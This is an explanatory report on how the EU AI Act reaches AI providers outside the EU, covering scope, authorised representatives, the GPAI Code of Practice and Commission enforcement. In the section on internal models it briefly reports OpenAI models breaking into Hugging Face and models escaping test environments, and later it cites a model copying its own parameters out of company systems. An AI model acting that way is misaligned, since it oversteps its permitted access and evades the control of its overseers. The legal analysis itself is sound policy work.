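# Enforcing the EU AI Act against AI providers outside the EU

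## Which providers outside the EU does the AI Act bind, and who enforces it?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until 2028. The Act bans a handful of practices, sets requirements for AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and has separate rules for the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Most developers of the largest models are American or Chinese, so the Act's effect depends a good deal on its reach over companies based outside the EU.

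Under Article 2(1), the AI Act binds providers wherever they are based if they supply the EU market or if their system's output is used in the EU. Point (a) covers every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model on the EU market, or puts a system into service in the EU. Point (b) covers deployers in the EU, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Point (c) adds providers and deployers outside the EU when their system's output is used in the EU. For example, the Act covers a Singapore firm that uses AI on its own servers to rank job applicants and sends the ranking to an employer in Lyon, even if the firm has never sold software in Europe. Point (c) applies only to systems, so the Act covers the provider of a model on its own only if the provider has placed that model on the EU market.

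The amendments of July 2026 did not change this rule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, replaced two paragraphs of Article 2 and added another, on product legislation and data protection. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows point (a) in its original wording.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

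A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a GPAI model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing it on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Both definitions apply whether or not anyone pays for the system or model. The Act also distinguishes models from systems. The European Commission explains in its answers to companies that a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

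The AI Act defines a GPAI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many other products, but it sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) added one. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is low, roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters. The guidelines' examples, as summarised in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, have 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and fall on both sides of it. The threshold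 is only indicative, so depending on its generality, a model may fall outside the definition despite exceeding the threshold or qualify without reaching it. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Systemic-risk models are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that level. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but the extra duties continue to apply unless the Commission agrees.

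| Provider of | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any GPAI model (Article 53) | Keep technical documentation for the AI Office; inform firms that build on the model; follow a policy on EU copyright law; publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative (Article 54). |
| An open-source GPAI model without systemic risk | Copyright policy and training summary only, if the licence is truly free, the weights are public and the provider does not monetise the model. |
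| A systemic-risk model, open-source or not (Article 55) | All the duties in the first row, and also: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its hardware. |

A provider can place a model on the market through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), a download, a cloud service or an application such as a web chatbot or phone app. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission tied every example in its final guidelines to the Union market, which it had not done consistently in the draft. A developer that offers its model everywhere except the EU has therefore not placed it on the market.

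If another firm builds that model into a product and sells it in Europe, the original developer keeps the duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the Union, according to PPC Land's account of the guidelines. If the developer has done so, the guidelines treat the firm that brings the product to Europe as the provider of both the model and the product. That firm then owes the AI Office documentation about training data and architecture that it may never have seen. An exclusion clause in a licence can therefore shift the duties from the developer to a company poorly placed to perform them.

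### Who enforces which rules, and from when

The Commission alone supervises GPAI models, through its AI Office. A market surveillance authority in each member state enforces the Act for most AI systems, but the Digital Omnibus moved some of that enforcement to the Commission. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office has exclusive competence over a system built on a GPAI model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

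National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities or financial institutions. National authorities also supervise customers who only use a system.

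If an American laboratory sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office in Brussels supervises both the model and the chatbot. National authorities supervise a hiring tool that an American start-up builds on the laboratory's model. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must reply within four months on whether it will act.

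The main dates, after the amendments, are these:

- 2 August 2025: duties for GPAI providers begin. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains its powers to enforce those duties.
- 2 December 2027: duties begin for high-risk systems in the areas that Annex III lists, such as hiring.
- 2 August 2028: duties begin for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

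For a year, GPAI providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Its powers to investigate, order corrections and fine began in August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Omnibus pushed back the two dates for the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until the end of 2027, enforcement against providers abroad will mostly concern GPAI models, the Act's bans and its transparency rules.

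### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use their strongest models in-house for months before release, and they never release some models at all. Whether the Act covers these internal models is unsettled. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026) recounts in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's own report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the break-in to a research model it used only internally.

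The wording of the Act favours the companies at first sight. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for GPAI models it mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a GPAI model any model used for research, development or prototyping before its release. Zhang Ying, in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reads these provisions together with the definition of a provider and finds a structural gap, because the duties to document, test and report depend on a model being on the market, and a research model that nobody intends to release is never placed there.

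*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the fullest case for coverage. It starts with internal AI systems and offers four readings of Article 2(1) under which the Act would cover them.

1. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it "for own use in the Union". Giving an in-house tool to staff in a Dublin office fits those words, which makes this the strongest of the four readings. It does nothing about a tool that only staff in California use.
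2. A company might also place a system on the market by using it in its own business, since other EU product rules define commercial activity broadly. This is the weakest reading. It strains the ordinary sense of "market", and Pistillo concedes that it would erase most of the difference between the Act's two triggers.
3. A company with staff in the EU may be a deployer under point (b), because a deployer is simply someone who uses a system. The argument is sound for a European subsidiary, but it yields little, as the Act places far lighter duties on users than on providers.
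4. Under point (c), a system that runs abroad is covered if its output is used in the Union, for instance when a research agent on American servers produces results for colleagues in Paris. The text supports this reading well. A company could avoid it by keeping the results away from its European staff.

All four readings concern systems, but the duties that matter most for a frontier laboratory apply to GPAI models. Pistillo connects the two through recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most internal models would qualify, since a model needs tools and an interface to do much useful work. The Commission similarly treats an AI agent as typically a system that contains a GPAI model.

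The same recital then removes much of this effect. The model duties do not apply "in any case" to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and the use does not affect people's rights. The Commission has officially adopted the reverse of this test, so internal use counts as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. Pistillo cites the Commission's example of "internal processes" in support of the second reading above, but these conditions make the example much weaker support.

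The exceptions in recital 97 are nonetheless the best argument for covering internal models, because the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A model that screens the company's own job applicants in Europe would very likely be covered, and one that operates the safety filters of a public chatbot probably would be too. A model that helps to design next year's models is harder to classify, because it may save the company years of work without being essential to any product now on sale. The legal basis is also weak, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, whose interpretation is final.

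Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If internal GPAI models were exempt, the Act could cover in-house systems that run on weaker, specialised models while leaving out the most capable ones. That would be an odd result for a law concerned with systemic risk, but courts do not usually fix an odd result by adding a trigger that the definition lacks.

Opponents of coverage can also cite two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built specifically for scientific research and development and put into service for that "sole purpose". This is a weak defence for a commercial laboratory, because a general model that also writes the company's software has more than one purpose, and recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. The Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means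 work at laboratory scale under controlled conditions. On that basis, a small model trained to exhibit a known fault so that researchers can study it would be exempt, but work on better training methods for commercial models would not. The analogy is imperfect, since chemicals law measures scale in tonnes, large projects such as CERN's collider are plainly still science, and EU data protection law takes a much broader view of research that includes privately funded work. Publication can also end the exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns academics that they may fall under the Act when they post models or code alongside their papers.

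Article 2(8) gives providers much stronger protection, because it exempts any research, testing or development activity on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports on lawyers who use this exemption to argue that the Act doesn't cover testing. Their argument is the stronger one for a model that has only ever been under test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* notes, but that rule seems meant for trials that a company plans rather than for unplanned escapes.

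This exemption has two limits. First, it protects less when a model is intended for release, because a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that the model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice has its signatories assess risks during development as well. Second, on Pistillo's reading, the exemption ends with the first real use, including use by the company's own staff, so a research model that engineers already use for their daily work is no longer merely being tested. When a particular model moved from testing to real use is a question of fact, and most of the evidence is in the developer's own records.

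## What does an authorised representative do, and what if a provider has none?

The AI Act requires non-EU providers of GPAI models and high-risk systems to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that accepts a written mandate to act for them. This gives EU officials someone closer who can produce a provider's records when they are kept in California or Hangzhou. Providers don't need a European office or subsidiary, because an outside agency can take on the role.

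### The mandate for a GPAI model

Article 54, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, works as follows.

1. Before placing the model on the EU market, the provider gives the representative a written mandate and the means to carry it out. The representative must show the mandate to the AI Office on request.
2. The representative verifies that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled all its duties under Article 53 and, for a systemic-risk model, Article 55.
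3. It keeps a copy of the documentation and the provider's contact details available to the authorities for ten years after the model enters the EU market.
4. On a reasoned request, it gives the AI Office the information needed to demonstrate compliance. It also cooperates in any action on the model, including when other firms have built the model into their products.
5. The authorities may address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider" on all compliance matters.
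6. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaching its obligations, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

Verifying compliance is the most demanding of these tasks. Friedl, in a commentary for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that it can require access to a wide range of internal documents. To confirm that a laboratory had properly tested a frontier model, a representative would have to do something close to an audit, yet Article 54 does not require representatives to have technical qualifications. A small agency will probably rely on the provider's assurances.

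The right to address the representative is more useful in practice. It saves the Commission from serving documents abroad, and a provider can hardly claim that a request sent to its own representative never arrived.

The duty to resign works well as a warning, because the AI Office learns of the suspected breach and the provider must find a new representative. But the Commission loses its contact in the EU just as a dispute begins. Article 54 provides no intermediate step, such as time for the provider to correct the problem, and does not settle whether a former representative must keep the documents for the rest of the ten years.

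### How the rule for high-risk systems differs

Article 22 creates a similar role for high-risk systems but relies more on the procedures of EU product-safety law. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and sign a declaration that it meets them. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 22* and the text of Article 54.

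| | GPAI model (Article 54) | High-risk system (Article 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Representative verifies | Technical documentation exists; provider has met all its duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Technical documentation and declaration of conformity exist; provider has carried out the conformity assessment |
| Keeps for ten years | Documentation and contact details | The same, plus the declaration and any certificate |
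| Supplies on request | Evidence of compliance, to the AI Office | Evidence of compliance, including logs under the provider's control, to the competent authority |
| Registration | No duty | Where required, registers the system in the EU database or checks part of the provider's entry |
| Reports the end of the mandate to | AI Office | Market surveillance authority and, where relevant, the body that certified the system |
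| Applies from | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

The representative for a high-risk system thus has less to verify. As Friedl points out, a company that imports such a system must also check that the provider has appointed a representative. The Act defines importers only for AI systems, so no importer performs this check for a model that a provider offers separately from a system.

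Friedl expected the duty to appoint a representative to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed it for high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms.

### Open models below and above the threshold

Under Article 54(6), providers of open-source GPAI models do not have to appoint a representative if the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which are the open models that most concern the Commission. Friedl's summary omits this limit.

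Suppose a developer in Hangzhou trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the systemic-risk threshold. It publishes the weights under a free licence and earns nothing from the model. It does not have to appoint a representative, give the AI Office technical documentation, or provide information to firms that build on the model. It must still follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If it neglects either duty, the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact about it.

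A year later the developer releases a successor under the same licence, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that this model poses systemic risk, so the open licence no longer reduces the developer's duties. The developer must appoint a representative before releasing the model in the EU, notify the Commission that the model has crossed the threshold, and perform every duty in Articles 53 and 55, from technical documentation to incident reports.

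The first model could also lose its exemption if the Commission designated it as a systemic-risk model. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says the criteria include the number of parameters, the training data and the number of registered users, so a small model might be designated if it became very popular. That model would already be on the market, so its developer could no longer appoint a representative "prior to" placing it there, and Article 54 sets no other deadline for that case.

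### Who is liable if the representative fails?

Friedl concludes that representatives risk fines because they count as "operators" under the Act and Article 99(4)(b) lists them. The amended text in Osborne Clarke supports this reading for high-risk systems, since Article 99(4)(b) penalises breaches of the "obligations of authorised representatives pursuant to Article 22" with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower figure. An agency with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €60,000, and only once Article 22 applies.

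The same reading does not work for GPAI models. Article 99(4)(b) does not mention Article 54, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine only "providers of general-purpose AI models". A representative may supply information or access on the provider's behalf, but if nothing arrives, the Commission can fine only the provider under that article. By contrast, Taylor Wessing (2022) describes an EU law on hosting services under which authorities can hold the legal representative liable for violations and member states must provide penalties. The AI Act has no comparable clause for GPAI representatives.

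Member states might still be able to penalise GPAI representatives. Article 99(1) requires national penalties for infringements by operators, which include both kinds of representative. The old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows that the Digital Omnibus extended this paragraph to "any infringement" and added administrative fines as a possible penalty. A member state could cite it to fine a GPAI representative that destroyed its files, for example. However, national authorities do not supervise GPAI models and the Act sets no maximum for such a fine, so a court might well doubt that the legislators intended to allow it. Under the Act as it stands, a GPAI representative probably faces more risk from a contract dispute with its client than from a regulator.

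A GPAI provider that doesn't appoint a representative breaches Article 54. The Commission can order it to comply and can fine it under Article 101. Article 99(4)(b), which Friedl also cites as a basis for fining such providers, penalises breaches by representatives, not by providers.

### Fines that nobody collects

The Commission can fine a provider even if it has no representative, staff or assets in the EU and ignores the Commission's letters. Courts in the member states can enforce the fine against bank accounts, property or payments that European customers owe the provider, but a company that gives its model away may have none of these. The Commission would then need help from a court in the provider's own country, and courts generally refuse to collect another government's regulatory fines.

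Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has been in this position for years under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. The GDPR also applies to companies abroad and requires many of them to appoint a representative. According to the Austrian privacy group noyb, the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities that enforce it have fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total. Clearview ignored these decisions and did not challenge them. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that, according to noyb, the company has no establishment in the EU and has not paid.

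Orders to appoint a representative were no more effective. In May 2023 the Austrian authority ordered Clearview to appoint one, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notice *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). The Dutch authority later fined the company €30.5 million and treated the missing representative as a separate violation, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The Dutch authority also threatened further penalties of more than €5 million. Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*.

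The Dutch authority has since said that it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. According to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, noyb reasons that executives could face jail, particularly if they travel to Europe. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine only the provider, not its managers.

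Clearview has contested enforcement in court only in Britain, where the regulator fined it £7.5 million. The Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The company argues that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The second argument suggests that the company fears losing its data more than paying the fine.

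Some unpaid fines can still be collected, though. Ireland's data-protection authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). This is mainly because a court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. Google and Meta have large European businesses, so Ireland can expect to collect any fines against them that the courts uphold. Even with a final judgment against Clearview in Europe, the authorities would still have to find assets to seize.

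### Cutting off the market

European authorities tried a different approach with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the Italian data protection authority asked the company for information on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, had no plans to enter the Italian market and was not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January the authority prohibited it from processing Italian users' data. The ban was still in force a year later, and the paper mentions no fine.

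In Germany, the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its apps, stop transferring data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. When DeepSeek did not comply, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The notices were not binding and neither company acted on them, so the app remained in German stores in January 2026. The commissioner relied on the GDPR's rules for transfers to other countries, but *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that these rules do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users.

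The Greek authority succeeded with a narrower demand. On 21 May 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to appoint a GDPR representative, and a week later DeepSeek named Prighter, a firm in Vienna. But appointing an agency costs little, and it did not end the Italian or German disputes. South Korea won much larger concessions. DeepSeek suspended downloads there in February 2025, let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and resumed service in April after accepting the regulator's corrections. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and the value of the Korean market. They add that Korean law requires foreign companies with a local business unit to designate that unit as their representative, while the GDPR allows them to use an outside agency. The AI Act allows this too, so even a provider that complies with Article 54 may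 have no assets in Europe.

Prighter's mandate concerns data protection, and no public record of a DeepSeek representative under the AI Act has emerged. This does not prove a breach. R1 was on the market before August 2025, so DeepSeek has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, and the open-source exemption may cover some of its models. Article 54 also does not require anyone to publish an appointment, so it is unconfirmed whether Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers have named representatives.

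Losing access to a market matters most to providers that want to operate there. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users opt out of having their data used for training, and Italy lifted the ban within weeks. DeepSeek had less reason to comply, although Christakis and Raj caution that the start-up, which had fewer than 200 employees, may simply have been overwhelmed.

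App stores, model-hosting platforms and cloud companies are easier to reach than an absent provider, because many of them have offices and revenue in the EU. But the Commission's power to restrict a GPAI model applies to the provider, so it would need another law or the store's cooperation to get an app store to act. The Commission has more influence than a regional data-protection authority because it supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the EU's ban on AI apps that create fake nude images took effect in December 2026, the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users.

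European customers may also press foreign providers to comply. From December 2027, a company that builds a hiring tool on a foreign model will have to document the tool and show that it meets the high-risk requirements, which will be difficult if the model's developer won't answer questions. An importer will also risk a fine if it fails to check that the provider has a representative. A provider that ignores the Act could therefore lose business customers long before anyone collects a fine from it.

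Each of these controls leaves gaps. When the Italian authority checked in January 2025, DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian stores but its website still worked. Open weights are even harder to control, because a platform can delete the files but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep running the model without the developer's help.

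## Which US and Chinese developers signed the Code of Practice, and what does signing change?

A year before it could enforce the rules for GPAI models, the Commission invited providers to sign a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only one of the three chapters. No Chinese company is on the Commission's list of signatories.

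### How the Code came about

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the first one. Work began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the text partly because they had no financial interests.

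The final version of the Code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the Code to 13 independent experts, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, copyright holders and civil society groups. Many of the companies that would have to follow the Code therefore had a say in it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, used their involvement as an argument for signing, and the IAPP quotes her as saying that the Code is "aligned with their needs".

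On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, declared the Code an adequate way for GPAI providers to demonstrate compliance. The providers' duties began the next day.

### What the three chapters require

The Code contains twelve commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures under them (EPRS, 2025). The transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models.

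Under the Transparency chapter, signatories document each model, and the Code provides a standard form for doing so. The details include the training data, the licence, and the energy and computing power used (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). One of the Copyright chapter's five measures commits signatories to identify and respect "rights reservations" when they collect text and images from the web. Copyright owners use these notices to refuse data mining of their work, often through robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid.

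Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter commit to much more. Each writes a framework explaining how it will identify and reduce systemic risks across its models, then a model report that applies the framework to a particular model and describes the risks found and the safeguards chosen. It sends both documents to the AI Office. The Act requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to do the underlying work but doesn't prescribe these two documents.

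Signatories also commit to reporting serious incidents, which Article 55 requires of non-signatories too. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) interprets this duty broadly to cover cyberattacks and other serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems.

The main benefit of the safety chapter for regulators in Brussels is that laboratories in California that sign it send their risk assessments without a formal demand. The quality of these assessments still depends on the laboratories, which write their own frameworks.

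The Signatory Taskforce, a forum chaired by the AI Office, discusses how to apply the Code in practice. Most signatories have joined, and it must meet at least once a year (Werner 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with a weakness in some safety frameworks. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes "marginal-risk clauses", under which a company might change its safety approach because a competitor has released a more capable and potentially unsafe model. The AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The clauses matter for enforcement abroad because the competitor may never have signed the Code. If the Commission cannot control that competitor's model, the signatories' own commitments may weaken.

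### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories on 9 September 2026. Eight are large or well-known American companies, Cohere is Canadian, and most of the others are European, such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. No later change has been reported.

| Developer | Chapters signed | How it must show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Writer | All three | It can rely on the Code |
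| xAI | Safety and Security | The Code for safety; other evidence for transparency and copyright |
| Meta | None | Other evidence throughout |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers | None | Other evidence throughout, for any duty that applies to their models |

The number of signatories has fallen since the spring. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* counted 26 at the start of August 2025. The European Commission's list had 28 names plus xAI on 17 April 2026, but only 21 names on 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Between those two dates, the list lost eight names (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing) and gained one, AI Studio Delta.

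No large developer has left, and neither the Commission nor the eight firms that did leave seem to have explained the departures. The timing suggests that some may have withdrawn before enforcement started, which any signatory is free to do. The firms may also never have been GPAI providers. The Code is open only to current or future providers of such models, and none of the eight is known for training one. If so, their departure doesn't affect enforcement, because they had no duties under Articles 53 and 55.

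### Why some developers stayed out

According to Jackson's report, Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also endorsed a petition by 40 large businesses to pause the rules, and said the rules would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that build on them.

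The complaint about scope has some merit, since the Act doesn't mention a safety framework or a model report. But a company that thinks these documents are excessive can prove its compliance in another way, and refusing to sign doesn't release Meta from any duty in the Act. Meta also doesn't object to written safety commitments in general. In September 2026 it joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Unlike the Code, which is backed by a law with fines, the accord is a form of self-regulation.

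xAI accused the Code of "overreach", according to the trade publication TechInformed, and signed only the safety chapter. This choice is less odd than it looks. Safety is where a provider of a systemic-risk model has most to prove, so the Code saves it the most argument there. Copyright is where a signature ties a company to specific rules about how it collects training data.

Signing the code doesn't imply approval of the rules, since Google and Microsoft both signed despite having concerns. Google shared several of Meta's worries. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could harm European AI. Microsoft said the Act needed to be simplified.

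None of the Chinese developers appears to have given a reason for staying out. TechInformed noticed their absence from the first list in August 2025, and they were still absent in April and September 2026. One guess is that they are reluctant to send internal documents to a foreign regulator. Another is that they are relying on the lighter duties for open-source models, though these apply only below the systemic-risk threshold and so exclude the largest models.

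*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The Commission does not appear to have replied directly, but it describes the Code as voluntary, which amounts to a denial. The Commission is right that signing is formally voluntary, as Meta's refusal shows. The American complaint is better understood as one about pressure, because the Commission has said openly that companies that don't sign can expect closer scrutiny.

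### What signing changes in law

Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with their general duties until a harmonised standard is published. Article 55(2) applies the same rule to the extra duties on providers of systemic-risk models. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the wording as amended in July 2026, grants a "presumption of conformity" only to providers that comply with harmonised standards. The Commission's guidelines draw the same contrast between the standards and the Code. Commentators sometimes say that signatories also enjoy the presumption, but the text does not support this.

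Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer did too little testing of whether its model can carry out cyberattacks. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard that covered such tests, the Commission would have to presume it had complied and find evidence to rebut that. If the developer had followed the Code instead, it could only offer that as evidence of compliance. The evidence would be strong, because the Commission has declared the Code adequate and would find it awkward to argue that following it was not enough. But the Commission could still conclude that the tests fell short of what Article 55 requires.

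Signing the Code proves little about compliance, because the company must also carry out the measures. The Code covers only the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1), so an American signatory must still appoint an authorised representative under Article 54 and notify the Commission when a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold.

Breaking a commitment in the Code is probably not an offence in itself. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act, withholding information or access to a model, and ignoring measures the Commission has requested, but it doesn't list breaches of a code. A signatory that ignored the copyright chapter would lose its easiest proof of compliance, but the Commission would still have to establish a breach of Article 53, which the same facts would often show.

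#### Scrutiny and fines

The European Commission has promised signatories more predictable supervision. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it committed to focusing its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, and said it would assume good faith if a company had not implemented every measure immediately after signing. This leniency made most sense in the first year, before enforcement began. Signing never protected a company from formal requests for information, and the Commission sent the first of these in August 2026.

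The Act's provision on fines is slightly more favourable to signatories than the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines say that the Commission "may" treat commitments implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor, while the Act's *Article 101* requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it sets the amount. Neither text sets a discount, so a signatory cannot calculate in advance how much signing would reduce a fine. A company that signed but did not implement its commitments could not expect much of a reduction.

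#### What a non-signatory must show

A provider that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. According to the Commission, the provider has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. Even if Meta refuses to sign, it may therefore still end up explaining, measure by measure, where its practice differs. This makes Kaplan's complaint stronger than the word "voluntary" suggests, although a gap analysis is only one example of an acceptable explanation.

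The Commission may also send non-signatories more requests for information and model access throughout each model's life, because it knows less about how these companies work. The same applies to a company that signs only part of the code, so xAI can expect extra questions about transparency and copyright but not, in principle, about safety.

The Commission has lost one possible way to extend the Code to companies that refuse to sign it. The original Article 56(6), shown beside the new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act never explained whether this would have bound companies that had not signed. The Digital Omnibus, whose text the European Union has published, removed the power in July 2026. The Commission may still adopt common rules for all GPAI providers under Article 56(9),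 but because the Code is already finished, it would first have to find the Code inadequate.

The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years. Signatories will then be invited to sign the new version, and any of them can drop out by not signing, without formally withdrawing.

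## What can the Commission do to a GPAI provider abroad, and what has it done so far?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand a GPAI provider's documents, test its models, order changes and impose fines. By early December it had apparently used only its power to demand documents.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
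| Article 91 | Request documents and answers | It needs them to assess compliance | Requests in August and October |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model | Earlier answers were insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | None |
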